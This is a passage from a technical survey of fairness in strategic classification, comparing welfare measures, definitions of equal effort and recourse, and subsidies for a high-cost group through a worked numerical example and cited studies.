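A group's welfare can stay the same even when some of its members lose. If nobody could change their score, the decision maker would set the threshold at 0.5, make no errors, and give each group a welfare of 0.5. When people can manipulate their scores and the threshold is 0.625, A's welfare is still 0.5, because its unqualified members gain as much as its qualified members lose. B's welfare falls to 0.4375. At a threshold of 0.75, both groups and the decision maker are worse off than they would be without manipulation. Hu and colleagues prove that this can also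 happen under other cost functions, and that all three can be worse off even when the decision maker subsidises B.

### How should the groups' welfare be combined?

A remedy that helps one group and hurts the other requires a judgement about how to weigh the two groups. The simplest approach is to add up everyone's welfare. This counts each group in proportion to its size, so harm to a small minority barely affects the total. Another approach is to look only at whoever is worst off. This has to be applied to group averages, because any rule that rejects someone leaves that person with zero welfare, so comparing the worst-off individuals isn't much use.

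Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, propose a compromise. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which someone has to choose between rules without knowing which of the affected people they will be. A cautious person would worry about ending up with very little, so the measure gives extra weight to gains for people who have least:

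W = b₁^α + b₂^α + … + b_n^α, with α between 0 and 1,

where b_i is now the benefit to person i. The closer α is to 1, the closer W is to a simple sum. Economists have shown that a few conditions, such as preferring any change that makes everyone better off and ignoring who is who, lead to a family of formulas that includes this one. At the other extreme of the family, only the worst-off person matters, except to break ties. For any α between 0 and 1, moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises W, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions by as much or more.

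Heidari and colleagues argue that their measure is better than just minimising inequality. In one of their examples, the first rule gives five people 0.8 each, and the second gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is equal, but the second leaves four people clearly better off and the fifth only 0.02 worse off. Their measure ranks the second rule higher, whereas looking only at the worst-off person would rank the first higher.

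The same problem affects proposals to equalise welfare between groups, such as the one in *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019). With a shared threshold, the groups in the running example have equal welfare only if the decision maker accepts everyone or nobody.

Maximising welfare alone would mean accepting everyone, so Heidari and colleagues look for the most accurate rule that keeps welfare above a chosen minimum. The benefits they measure depend only on the decision and the person's true qualification, so anyone applying the method to strategic classification would have to subtract manipulation costs.

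Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, allow a different weight for each person:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_nu_n,

where u_i is person i's utility and the weights sum to 1. Equal weights give the simple average, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the rule usually associated with Rawls. Weights can also favour a group because it is disadvantaged, even when it isn't currently the worst off.

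That distinction matters in the running example. Suppose the decision maker can choose between a shared threshold of 0.65 and separate thresholds of 0.75 for A and 0.625 for B, and that the separate thresholds eliminate all errors. Welfare is 0.475 for A and 0.4125 for B under the shared threshold, and 0.375 for A and 0.4375 for B under the separate thresholds. The shared threshold gives higher average welfare and higher welfare for the worse-off group, which is B under the shared threshold and A under the separate ones. Moving to separate thresholds gains B 0.025 and loses A 0.1, so it increases a weighted sum of welfare only if B's weight is more than four times A's.

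Hu and Chen also try to work backwards from a rule's decisions to the weights it implies. They prove that, given a fixed number of acceptances, any set of decisions maximises welfare under some set of weights. In their formula, each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much they gain from acceptance. But with yes-or-no decisions, this makes everyone's weighted gain equal, so accepting the same number of other people would produce the same welfare. The weights therefore can't explain why the rule accepted these people and not others.

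Their other main result doesn't depend on weights. They trained a linear classifier on American census data and limited how closely its scores could be associated with sex, measuring each group's welfare by its acceptance rate. At some points, tightening the limit left men, women and the decision maker each worse off or no better off. People in this model don't respond to the rule, but the result shows that reducing the disparity between groups doesn't guarantee that either group is better off.

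### Do subsidies and wasted effort count as losses?

When the decision maker subsidises B's costs, Hu and colleagues count the spending as a loss only to the decision maker. They add λ times the amount spent to the decision maker's penalty for errors, where λ is how much a unit of spending matters relative to errors. The only costs they count in B's welfare are those its members pay themselves.

A subsidy can therefore raise B's welfare while increasing total spending on manipulation. Suppose the threshold in the running example stays at 0.75 and the decision maker pays half of B's costs. B's welfare rises from 0.3125 to 0.375, a gain of 0.0625 per member. The subsidy costs the decision maker 0.125 per member of B, twice as much. In return, the decision maker no longer rejects the 12.5% of B who are qualified but couldn't afford to reach the threshold. If a unit of spending counts the same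 whoever pays it, the subsidy is worthwhile overall only if correcting each of these errors is worth more than 0.5 to the decision maker.

If manipulation has no other benefit, all of this spending is wasted. But the amount a group wastes is a poor guide to how much the rule harms it. Without a subsidy, A spends 0.125 per member at a threshold of 0.75 and B spends 0.0625, because fewer members of B can afford to reach the threshold. Spending alone would make A look like the disadvantaged group. Measures of effort should be designed to avoid the same mistake.

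Effort isn't necessarily wasted if it makes people better qualified. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, argue that it shouldn't automatically count as a burden in that case. They use three separate measures:

- the decision maker's welfare, which is its accuracy before people respond;
- social welfare, which is the average change in people's true qualification, together with a penalty if anyone's qualification falls;
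- the welfare of the people subject to the rule, which depends on how far the rule underestimates their current qualification.

The third measure is E[min{f(x) − h(x), 0}], where f(x) is the probability that the rule accepts someone with features x and h(x) is the probability that they are qualified. It doesn't include costs, so it can't replace the social burden when the concern is unequal costs. In the running example, it is −0.25 for both groups at a threshold of 0.75, even though the rule ends up rejecting a quarter of B's qualified members and none of A's.

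Xie and Zhang show that the three goals can conflict even if the rule is perfectly accurate. In one example, an applicant's fit for a job is 4x(1 − x), where x is their skill, so people can be overqualified as well as underqualified. The employer uses this formula as its rule, but applicants can see only whether a little more skill would help them. Applicants with a skill of 0.4 see that it would and overshoot to 0.8, which lowers their fit from 0.96 to 0.64.

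They propose minimising a weighted sum of three losses, one for each measure, with weights chosen by the decision maker. They tested this on artificial data, German credit records and Californian income data. Giving more weight to avoiding underestimates reduced accuracy in all three cases, while giving more weight to improvement usually reduced it only slightly. They assumed the same costs for everyone within each dataset, so the tests don't show how these trade-offs would affect a high-cost group.

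## What would it mean to equalise effort?

Equal effort has several rival definitions, and the shared threshold of 0.75 in the running example is fair under some and unfair under others. Most come from research on recourse, which is a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing features they control. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) introduced recourse as something a good classifier should offer.

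Unlike social burden, definitions based on recourse cover everyone the rule would reject if nobody responded, whether or not they are qualified. In the running example, these are the people with original scores below 0.75, who make up three quarters of each group. As before, b_g(x, σ) is a person's lowest cost of reaching the threshold.

### Equal distance or equal chances

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, want the average cost of acceptance among the rejected to be the same in both groups:

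E[b_A(x, σ) | x < σ, group A] = E[b_B(x, σ) | x < σ, group B].

Gupta and colleagues defend equal recourse by appealing to agency. Suppose a lender tells rejected applicants from one group to take a cheap course on money management and those from another to double their net worth. Only the first group can act on the advice. Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equal recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, because that complaint rests on the assumption that the original standard was right.

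Equalising recourse requires changing the decision rule itself, because people can ignore better advice and take the easiest route. Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for unequal recourse on four datasets about credit and reoffending. The gap between groups shrank by 51% to 100% on the training data, but only by 0% to 55% on new data. Accuracy fell by no more than about 1%.

Averages are also sensitive to extreme cases. One rejected person who is very far from the threshold can create a large gap between groups. Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, avoid this by fixing an effort budget δ and asking what share of the rejected could get in without exceeding it:

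P[b_A(x, σ) ≤ δ | x < σ, group A] = P[b_B(x, σ) ≤ δ | x < σ, group B].

Adding one person whose cost is M to a group of n rejected people can change the average cost by about M/n, but it changes the share whose cost is within the budget by at most 1/n. The disadvantage of using the share is that it treats everyone beyond the budget the same, so with a budget of 1, someone who would need to spend 1.1 counts the same as someone who would need to spend 10.

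Guldogan and colleagues tested three ways of training classifiers to meet their definition. On Californian income data, the largest difference between one sex's chance and the overall chance fell from 3.1 percentage points to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the error rate rose from 18.4% to between 19.3% and 20%. In simulations where rejected people improved over several rounds, the groups' scores converged faster than under the other definitions they tried. However, they chose the formula for how much people improve in these simulations, and gave both groups the same one.

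### Equal reward for equal effort

Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, start from the reward that effort brings. They propose three definitions, each of which requires a different average to be equal across groups:

- **Bounded effort:** the largest reward a person can get with effort of at most δ.
- **Threshold reward:** the least effort a person needs for a reward of at least δ.
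- **Effort-reward:** the largest value of reward minus effort that a person can achieve.

When the decision is simply yes or no, the reward is 1 for someone who goes from rejection to acceptance and 0 for everyone else. Threshold reward, applied to the rejected, is then the same as equal recourse. Bounded effort becomes

P[x < σ and b_g(x, σ) ≤ δ | group g],

which differs from equal improvability only in being a share of the whole group instead of a share of the rejected. It equals the group's rejection rate multiplied by its improvability. Guldogan and colleagues use this to prove that a rule satisfying any two of bounded effort, equal improvability and demographic parity must satisfy the third. (Demographic parity here applies to decisions on people's original features.) A rule that rejects the groups at different rates therefore can't satisfy both effort definitions, provided that some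 rejected people are within the budget.

Oddly, equalising bounded effort can make the low-cost group, A, far better off. In the running example, with a budget of 1, 25% of group A and 12.5% of group B can gain acceptance through effort, for any thresholds between 0.25 and 1. One way to equalise these shares is to cut A's threshold to 0.125, so that only 12.5% of A has anything left to gain. The rule would then accept the other 87.5% of A without any effort. Effort-reward has the same flaw because it too counts only the gains from responding. Group welfare avoids it by including people who are accepted without effort.

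Results under threshold reward also depend on the chosen reward level, δ. When Heidari and colleagues applied their definitions to models that predict students' grades, the same linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair under threshold reward, depending on δ. Effort-reward doesn't need a δ, but subtracting effort from reward requires an exchange rate between them. The running example has one because it measures cost against an acceptance worth 1. An auditor with data on grades and study habits would have to choose one.

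### The unit of effort decides the verdict

The table applies four of these definitions to the running example at a shared threshold of 0.75. It measures effort first in points of score and then in cost.

| What has to be equal | Effort in score points (A, B) | Effort in cost (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort needed by the rejected | 0.375, 0.375 | 1.5, 3 |
| Share of the rejected within the budget | 13.3%, 13.3% (budget 0.1) | 33.3%, 16.7% (budget 1) |
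| Share of the whole group that can gain within the budget | 10%, 10% (budget 0.1) | 25%, 12.5% (budget 1) |
| Average reward minus effort | 0.469, 0.469 | 0.125, 0.0625 |

Under every definition, the rule is fair when effort is measured in score points and unfair to B when it is measured in cost, so the choice of unit matters more here than the choice of definition.

The published tests mostly measure effort in units like score points. Gupta and colleagues assign every feature the same cost of change, 1. In the Californian test, Guldogan and colleagues let both men and women rise by up to three levels of education, which assumes that a level costs both groups the same. Both formulas could use group-specific costs, but someone would have to measure them. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, criticise earlier work on unequal recourse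 for handling only groups with the same cost function.

Measuring effort in score points rather than cost can even reverse which group appears worse off. Suppose that, after everyone has responded, the people still rejected in group A have scores between 0 and 0.5 and are 0.5 short of the threshold on average. Those still rejected in group B have scores between 0 and 0.625 and are only 0.4375 short on average. Group A appears worse off in score points only because more of its members just below the threshold were able to reach it. The average cost of reaching the threshold for those still rejected is 2 in A and 3.5 in B.

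Equalising cost among the rejected creates a different problem, because it can make effort unequal among the qualified. If A's threshold stays at 0.75, B's would have to fall to 0.375 to bring its average cost down to 1.5. Equal improvability with a budget of 1 leads to the same thresholds. Everyone in B who starts at 0.25 or above would then get in, so a quarter of the group would be false positives. Qualified members of B would incur no cost, while those in A would incur 0.25 on average.

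### Effort as rank within one's own group

The economist John Roemer's account of equality of opportunity suggests a way to measure effort without knowing costs. People can't control circumstances such as the family they were born into, so he ranks them only against others in the same circumstances. On this view, a student in the top tenth of a poor school has made as much effort as one in the top tenth of a rich school, even if their scores differ.

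Heidari and colleagues turn this into a formula. The effort of raising a feature from x to x′ is

max{0, Q_g(x′) − Q_g(x)},

where Q_g(x) is the rank of x within group g. If many people in a group already have the higher value, the formula treats reaching it as easy. If hardly anyone does, it treats reaching it as hard. When there are several features, they average the effort across them and can add a fixed cost for making any change at all.

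This suits groups whose original scores differ because of disadvantage. It doesn't work in the running example, where both groups' scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Rank is then the same as score, so the average gap to the threshold is 0.375 in both groups, even though closing it costs group B twice as much.

Ranks can reflect the difference in costs once people have responded. At that point, half of A and 37.5% of B have scores of 0.75 or above. If a person's rank is the share of their group with a lower score, those still rejected have to climb 0.25 on average in A and 0.3125 in B. So this measure detects unequal costs only through their past effects, and here it understates the difference. It could also be misleading, since a group may have few high scores because few of its members knew that a high score would help, rather than because high scores were hard to get.

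### When one change leads to another

von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, begin with an example in which equal acceptance rates hide unequal recourse. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes are twice as spread out in one of them. A lender approves everyone above the average. It accepts half of each group and makes no errors, but the rejected people in the more spread-out group are twice as far from approval.

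Their main objection to measuring distance is that features affect each other. A higher income, for example, usually leads to higher savings. Suppose a lender adds up income and savings, and that each extra unit of income raises savings by 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. If one applicant from each group is 0.3 short of the lender's cutoff, the one in A needs a rise in income of 0.2 and the one in B needs 0.25.

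Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore define the cost of recourse as

r(x) = the lowest cost of any action after which the rule accepts the resulting features,

where the resulting features include any knock-on effects. Group-level fairness requires the average of r among the rejected to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires each person's r to be what it would have been if they had belonged to the other group.

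Equal averages don't guarantee individual fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides who succeeds, but heads wins in one group and tails wins in the other. Both groups have the same average success rate, yet each person would have had the opposite result in the other group.

One way to guarantee individual fairness is to use only features that group membership doesn't affect. In simulations, this reduced accuracy from 86–91% to 58–67%. Adding the hidden personal factors behind the other features restored most of the accuracy, but the simulations used the exact values of these factors, which a real lender wouldn't have. The guarantee also assumes that a given action would cost a person the same in either group, so it doesn't cover the running example, where a member of B who starts at 0.4 would face a cost of 2.8, compared with 1.4 if they had the same score in A.

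Comparing similar people, rather than averages, gives a result that doesn't depend on who remains among the rejected. In the running example, B's cost is twice A's at every score below the threshold, both before and after people respond. Ustun and colleagues used loan data on 1,000 people to compare men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. They found that the cost of recourse could differ between the men and women even when the model ignored gender. Comparing similar people still requires the auditor to know what each change costs.

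Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, want people with almost the same features to incur almost the same cost, regardless of group. They prove that, under common conditions, a fixed threshold cannot achieve this if it is out of reach for some people. At a threshold of 0.75, for instance, the cost to members of A jumps from 0 to 1 at a starting score of 0.5. They propose a randomised threshold to smooth out the jump.

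This jump in cost isn't obviously unfair, though. Those who incur a cost of 1 get an acceptance worth 1, so people on either side of the jump have a net gain of about zero. The jump in the decision matters more if the person accepted and the person rejected were both only just qualified.

### Effort people have already made

All of these definitions except Roemer's are based on what a person would have to do next. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead consider what the person has already done. Two applicants can have identical CVs even though one had to work much harder for theirs.

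They borrow a formula from physics, in which force equals mass times acceleration:

effort = inertia × acceleration.

Inertia stands for disadvantages outside a person's control, such as growing up in poverty. Acceleration is how fast a relevant feature is improving. It is calculated from the feature's running total, so that someone with a rising income gets credit even if the rises are getting smaller. For example, a person who earns $60,000, $90,000 and $100,000 in successive years has running totals of $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. The total grows by $90,000 and then by $100,000, so the acceleration is $10,000. This equals the latest rise in income and does not count the earlier rise of $30,000.

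Their group definition requires people who have made equal effort to have equal chances of a given prediction:

P[prediction = 1 | effort = e, group A] = P[prediction = 1 | effort = e, group B], for every e.

They also propose an individual version, in which two people's similarity depends partly on their effort and partly on totals such as income over several years.

Nguyen and colleagues tested part of this idea in a preregistered experiment with 149 American graduates. Participants saw pairs of people with different histories of either arrests or household income. They rated how similar the two people were and chose risk scores they considered fair. The ratings of overall difference correlated more strongly with differences in trend (0.71 for arrests and 0.79 for income) than with differences in totals (0.50 and 0.65). Differences in the risk scores showed the same pattern.

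This is good evidence that trends affect people's judgements, but weaker evidence that people were rewarding effort, because a falling number of arrests is also a reason to expect fewer in future. Comparing trends with totals also doesn't test the inertia part of the formula.

When costs differ, inertia is the most important part of the formula. Suppose one person in each group of the running example has raised their score by 0.1. Their trends are identical, but the increase cost the person in A 0.4 and the person in B 0.8. The formula captures this difference only if B's inertia is twice A's, so someone still has to decide how much harder each step is for B. Rewarding trends could also encourage a new kind of gaming, in which people hold back early so they can show improvement later.

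### Is equal power to manipulate worth having?

The case for making effort equally available is obvious if effort makes people better qualified. It is less clear for manipulation, which may only help people mislead the decision maker. Guldogan and colleagues therefore exclude manipulation from their definition and count only changes to features that affect a person's true qualification.

The running example adds to the objection. If group B's cost fell from 8 to 4, the groups would have equal power, and a threshold of 0.75 would sort both perfectly. Each group would then have a social burden of 0.25 and a welfare of 0.375. If group A's cost rose from 4 to 8 instead, the groups would also have equal power, but a threshold of 0.625 would sort both perfectly, and each would have a burden of 0.125 and a welfare of 0.4375. So if nobody becomes better qualified, both groups are better off when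 manipulation is equally hard for them than when it is equally easy, as long as the decision maker lowers the threshold to match.

Keswani and Celis reply that manipulation can correct a wrong decision. For example, Black activists whose posts are censored by social media platforms for mentioning terms associated with race change certain words or post screenshots to get past the filter. These workarounds don't make the posts less offensive, because the posts weren't offensive to begin with.

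Their other example is about credit scores. Two people have the same income, card debt and credit limit, and each receives a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One uses all of it to pay off debt, while the other pays off $600 and saves the rest. The first ends up with a higher credit score, although both are arguably about equally likely to repay a loan. If a lender relies on a score like this, a qualified person may need to know how to improve it to get a loan.

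Keswani and Celis accept that lowering the cost of manipulation could lead to more gaming. They blame this on decision makers' use of features that only superficially predict qualification, and argue that using such features doesn't justify higher costs for one group, especially if those features already favour the majority.

Whether halving B's manipulation cost corrects errors depends on the threshold. At 0.75, it would let in exactly the qualified members whom the rule now rejects. At 0.625, where the rule makes no errors in B, it would let in the unqualified members who start between 0.375 and 0.5, or 12.5% of the group.

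The reply is therefore strongest when a rule wrongly rejects many people and the decision maker can't or won't fix it. It supports lower costs for qualified people, but not for everyone the rule rejects. An easy way around a content filter helps people who post abuse as well as those whose posts were harmless. Restricting Keswani and Celis's measure to qualified people avoids counting the abusers' difficulties as a harm, but it doesn't stop abusers from using the same workaround.

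## Does subsidising the high-cost group help it?

If the threshold stays the same, subsidising group B's manipulation costs cannot make its members worse off. But a decision maker who can change the threshold may raise it at the same time, and the increase can hurt members of B more than the subsidy helps them.

### Proportional and flat subsidies

Hu and colleagues analyse two schemes in which the decision maker pays part of B's costs and none of A's. Under a proportional subsidy, members of B pay a fraction β of the cost of any change they make. Under a flat subsidy, the decision maker pays up to a fixed amount α per person, and the person pays whatever is left. To move from x to y, a member of B pays

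β(c_B(y) − c_B(x)) with a proportional subsidy, or

max{0, c_B(y) − c_B(x) − α} with a flat one.

Even with a subsidy, people won't spend more than 1 themselves. A proportional subsidy therefore lets them make changes that cost up to 1/β in total, and a flat subsidy lets them make changes that cost up to 1 + α. In the running example, a proportional subsidy of one half and a flat subsidy of 1 both double the largest rise that B will make, from 0.125 to 0.25. The threshold that classifies everyone in B correctly rises from 0.625 to 0.75, which also classifies everyone in A correctly.

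The decision maker chooses the threshold and the subsidy together, to minimise its penalty for errors plus λ times the subsidy paid per applicant.

Suppose both kinds of error count as 1 in the running example, and the subsidy is proportional. The decision maker does best to pay half of B's costs if λ is 2/3 or less, a smaller share if λ is between 2/3 and 2, and nothing if λ is above 2. Paying half removes every error only if the threshold is 0.75.

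Subsidies and higher thresholds tend to go together. At a threshold of 0.625, the decision maker's only errors are the unqualified members of A whom it accepts. Subsidising B at that threshold would leave those errors in place and let in unqualified members of B as well. The decision maker benefits from the subsidy only if it also raises the threshold. The higher threshold keeps out the unqualified members of A, and the subsidy allows qualified members of B to reach it.

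Both schemes require the decision maker to know who belongs to B and to treat them differently, which is in tension with the model's ban on separate thresholds.

### How a subsidy can leave both groups worse off

Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can make some people in both groups worse off and nobody in either group better off, compared with the threshold the decision maker would choose if it couldn't offer a subsidy. This can happen when the decision maker chooses the combination of subsidy and threshold that is best for itself.

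Their main example has two equally large groups with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cost scales are 8√x + x for A and 12√x for B. Members of A are qualified if they score at least 0.4, and members of B if they score at least 0.3. Both kinds of error count as 1, and λ is 3/4. The table compares the decision maker's best choices with and without a proportional subsidy.

| | No subsidy | Best subsidy |
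|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the cost that B pays (β) | 1 | 0.558 |
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Group A gets in from | 0.272 | 0.4 |
| Group B gets in from | 0.3 | 0.348 |
| Cost to a member of B who starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Group A's welfare | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Group B's welfare | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Decision maker's total penalty | 0.064 | 0.052 |

Without the subsidy, the rule accepts every qualified member of B. The subsidy comes with a higher threshold, which those who start between 0.3 and 0.348 can't afford to reach. Others still get in but pay more. For someone who starts at 0.35, reaching the new threshold costs about 1.77, and the subsidy covers only 0.78. The remaining 0.99 is about twice what they would have paid to reach the old threshold.

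Group A loses even more. Its unqualified members who start between 0.272 and 0.4 are no longer accepted, and its qualified members have to move further to be accepted, without a subsidy. B ends up with higher welfare than A, so this outcome would count as a success if the only test were whether B was behind.

In this example, though, whether the subsidy hurts or helps B depends on a near tie between two thresholds. Without a subsidy, the threshold of 0.398 wrongly accepts 12.8% of A, while a threshold of 0.546 would wrongly reject 13.0% of B. If the decision maker considered false positives just 2% worse than false negatives, it would choose the higher threshold even without a subsidy. B's members would then be accepted only from 0.43 upwards, and the same subsidy would lower this to 0.348 and raise the group's welfare from 0.51 to 0.56.

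There is a simple reason why qualified people can pay more with a subsidy than without one. For a threshold to sort B perfectly, someone who is only just qualified must have to spend exactly 1 to reach it. This is true whatever the subsidy, because the decision maker raises the threshold to match. A better-qualified member of B who starts at x then pays

1 − β(c_B(x) − c_B(τ_B)),

where τ_B is again the lowest qualified score. People who start further ahead pay less, but the subsidy shrinks their advantage along with everyone's costs. So if the decision maker sorts B perfectly both before and after it introduces a proportional subsidy, every qualified member of B who has to move pays more afterwards, apart from those who are only just qualified. This holds for any shape of cost scale.

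### The old threshold decides who gains

The running example shows the same effect with linear costs. In the table, the burden is B's social burden after any subsidy.

| Threshold | Subsidy | Burden on B | Welfare (A, B) | Errors among all applicants | Subsidy per member of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | None | 0.125 | 0.5, 0.4375 | 6.25% | 0 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.5 | 0.375, 0.3125 | 6.25% | 0 |
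| 0.75 | Half of costs | 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 | None | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | Flat, up to 1 | 0.125 | 0.375, 0.4375 | None | 0.1875 |
| 0.625 | Half of costs | 0.0625 | 0.5, 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.125 |

If the threshold was already 0.75, subsidising half of B's costs cuts B's burden from 0.5 to 0.25 and does not affect A. If the decision maker raises the threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 when introducing the subsidy, B's burden doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. For example, the cost to a member of B who starts at 0.6 rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Nobody in either group gains from this change, so it is another instance of the theorem.

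For old thresholds in between, the answer depends partly on the measure. A half subsidy with a new threshold of 0.75 raises B's burden if the old threshold was below about 0.677, and lowers B's welfare if it was below 0.6875. Near those points, some members of B gain while others lose. For example, if the old threshold was 0.7, those who start below 0.65 pay less than before or get in for the first time, while those who start between 0.65 and 0.75 pay more.

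A decision maker that most wants to avoid wrongful rejections will start with a threshold of 0.625, where there are none, while a lender more worried about defaults will start at 0.75. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) similarly finds that when a shared threshold must never admit anyone who doesn't qualify, the group that can manipulate most determines how high it has to be. Subsidies pose the greatest risk to B when the decision maker was already taking care not to reject B's qualified members.

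Hu and colleagues give a linear example of such a decision maker, which considers false negatives twice as bad as false positives. They report that it pays 0.6% of B's costs and raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.552, leaving both groups slightly worse off. However, under the penalties they state, it would do better to offer no subsidy. In the running example, by contrast, if the decision maker considers false negatives slightly worse than false positives and λ is 2/3 or less, its best choice is to offer a half subsidy and set the threshold at 0.75, up from 0.625 without a subsidy.

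### Flat subsidies protect B better but cost more

For members of B, a flat subsidy has the same effect as a lower threshold. If the threshold is 0.75 and the decision maker pays up to 1 of the cost, someone who starts at x pays 8(0.75 − x) − 1. This equals 8(0.625 − x), which is what they would pay at a threshold of 0.625 with no subsidy. Raising the threshold from 0.625 to 0.75 while introducing the flat subsidy therefore doesn't affect B, but A still loses.

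Hu and colleagues state that flat subsidies, too, can lower the average welfare of both groups. B's average welfare falls only if the decision maker raises the threshold by more than the subsidy covers.

A flat subsidy can also raise B's welfare and reduce errors at the same time in cases where no proportional subsidy can. Suppose the threshold in the running example starts at 0.625. No proportional subsidy can then achieve both, whatever the new threshold. With a half subsidy, for instance, B gains only if the new threshold is below 0.6875, and errors fall only if it is above 0.6875. With a flat subsidy of 1 and a new threshold of 0.74, B's welfare rises by 0.01 and errors fall from 6.25% to 1%.

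But a decision maker that cares only about its own penalty has no reason to choose the flat scheme, because both schemes remove all errors at 0.75 and the proportional one costs a third less.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

Hu and colleagues suggest that a conscientious decision maker can avoid harming B by "making sure to classify agents in the same way" when it offers a subsidy. To protect B, however, the decision maker has to keep the published threshold the same, not just accept the same members. In the running example, the rule accepts exactly the same members of B at a threshold of 0.625 with no subsidy and at 0.75 with a half subsidy, but they pay more in the second case.

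With a fixed threshold, the subsidy can't hurt either group, because every member of B faces lower costs for the same target and nothing changes for A. But the decision maker may not want to offer a subsidy on these terms. At 0.625, B's welfare rises to 0.5, but the decision maker pays 0.125 per member of B and doubles its errors (last row of the table). At 0.75, by contrast, it would keep the threshold where it was anyway.

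A promise to keep the threshold fixed makes a difference only when the decision maker would do better by breaking it. A decision maker that values B's welfare for its own sake might still make such a promise. If the decision maker doesn't, a regulator would have to require the promise and also prevent the decision maker from withdrawing the subsidy.

### Would everyone prefer a world without manipulation?

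As the running example showed, both groups and the decision maker can be worse off than if nobody could manipulate. A subsidy doesn't necessarily change this. With a half subsidy, a threshold of 0.75 accepts exactly the people whom a threshold of 0.5 would accept without manipulation, but members of each group spend an average of 0.125 on manipulation, and the decision maker spends another 0.125 per member of B on the subsidy.

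Hu and colleagues' example is more complicated because the groups also have different true thresholds. Members of A are qualified at scores of 0.4 or above and have a manipulation cost of 3 per unit of score. For B, the threshold is 0.3 and the cost is 4. Without manipulation, a shared threshold of 0.35 misclassifies 5% of each group, and each group has a welfare of 0.65. With manipulation, the decision maker sets a threshold of 0.64 and misclassifies about 9% of each group. Welfare falls to 0.53 for A and 0.485 for B.

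Hu and colleagues then have the decision maker pay about 19% of B's costs and raise the threshold to 0.733. Under the penalties they state, the decision maker would do best to pay 42%, which removes all errors at that threshold. With this correction, the subsidy barely harms B, whose welfare is 0.483, but A's welfare still falls to 0.43. The decision maker's total penalty per applicant is 0.05 without manipulation, 0.06 with the 42% subsidy and 0.09 with no subsidy, so the main conclusion that all three parties do best when nobody can manipulate still holds.

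This suggests that money for subsidies might be better spent on making features harder to manipulate, for instance by verifying them. But the comparison leaves out the cost of doing so. It also assumes that the decision maker would lower the threshold once manipulation stopped. A decision maker that kept the threshold at 0.75 would reject half of the qualified people in each group of the running example.

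### Subsidies for recourse

The results are more encouraging when the subsidy pays for changes that make people better qualified. Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, study a lender that keeps its rule secret but can tell rejected applicants how to gain acceptance. Their model works as follows:

1. The lender trains a classifier and accepts or rejects each applicant.
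2. For each rejected applicant, it works out the cheapest real improvement that would lead to acceptance, such as paying off debt. It then decides whether to recommend it.
3. Accepted applicants, and people who receive a recommendation, each make the successful features public with a fixed probability.
4. Rejected applicants follow their recommendation, falsely copy a set of successful features, or do nothing, depending on which is best for them.

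The lender gains 1 from accepting a qualified applicant and loses 1 from accepting an unqualified one, so it benefits when people follow its recommendations. But each recommendation also gives others features to copy, and these are especially useful because they lie close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection. Chen and colleagues show that a lender may therefore withhold recommendations from most applicants, or even all.

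A third party, such as a government, can pay part of the cost of recourse for everyone. Applicants then pay a fraction β of the cost of a real improvement, while copying costs as much as before. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the lender's rule and the set of public features stay fixed, a larger subsidy never reduces the share of rejected people who choose recourse. It also increases the lender's utility if the cost curves for recourse and copying cross only once.

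They measure social cost as the extra amount people have to pay for recourse because the lender withheld better recommendations. With a single score, it is

β · n · w · (z − σ),

where n is the number of rejected people, w is the cost per unit of score, z is the lowest successful score that is public and σ is the threshold. Halving β halves this cost, and also halves the difference in it between groups. The proof gives both groups the same w, but the difference would shrink in the same proportion if their costs differed.

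Suppose that in the running example raising one's score is a real improvement, everyone knows the threshold of 0.75, and copying is impossible. If the third party pays the same share of everyone's costs, the gap between the groups' take-up of recourse grows before it closes.

| Fraction of the cost that applicants pay | Rejected members of A who take recourse | Rejected members of B who take recourse | Gap in percentage points |
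|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 17 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 1/3 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 1/6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

This is because a modest subsidy brings recourse within reach of more people in A than in B. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap must eventually shrink, but this guarantee is weak. Everyone takes recourse when it is free, so the gap must close by then, but it may not close until the subsidy covers almost the whole cost. B still gains at every step in the table, whereas it becomes worse off in the example from Hu and colleagues.

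Chen and colleagues ran simulations on data about law students, incomes and credit, comparing groups by race, sex and age respectively. They ran each simulation 100 times with random costs, and each set of successful features had a 70% chance of becoming public. Without large subsidies, giving recommendations to more people generally led to more copying and less recourse. The gaps between groups shrank considerably when applicants paid 40% of the cost or less. When they paid 60% or more, the gap in recourse could grow. (The paper is inconsistent about whether its percentages refer to the share that applicants pay or the share they save, but only this reading fits its explanation.)

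The simulations show how a subsidy could work, but not how large it would need to be in practice. The costs were random numbers rather than estimates of what applicants face, and everyone in a given run had the same cost formula. Chen and colleagues also don't settle how to weigh the expense of the subsidy against its benefits.

### Why the two results differ

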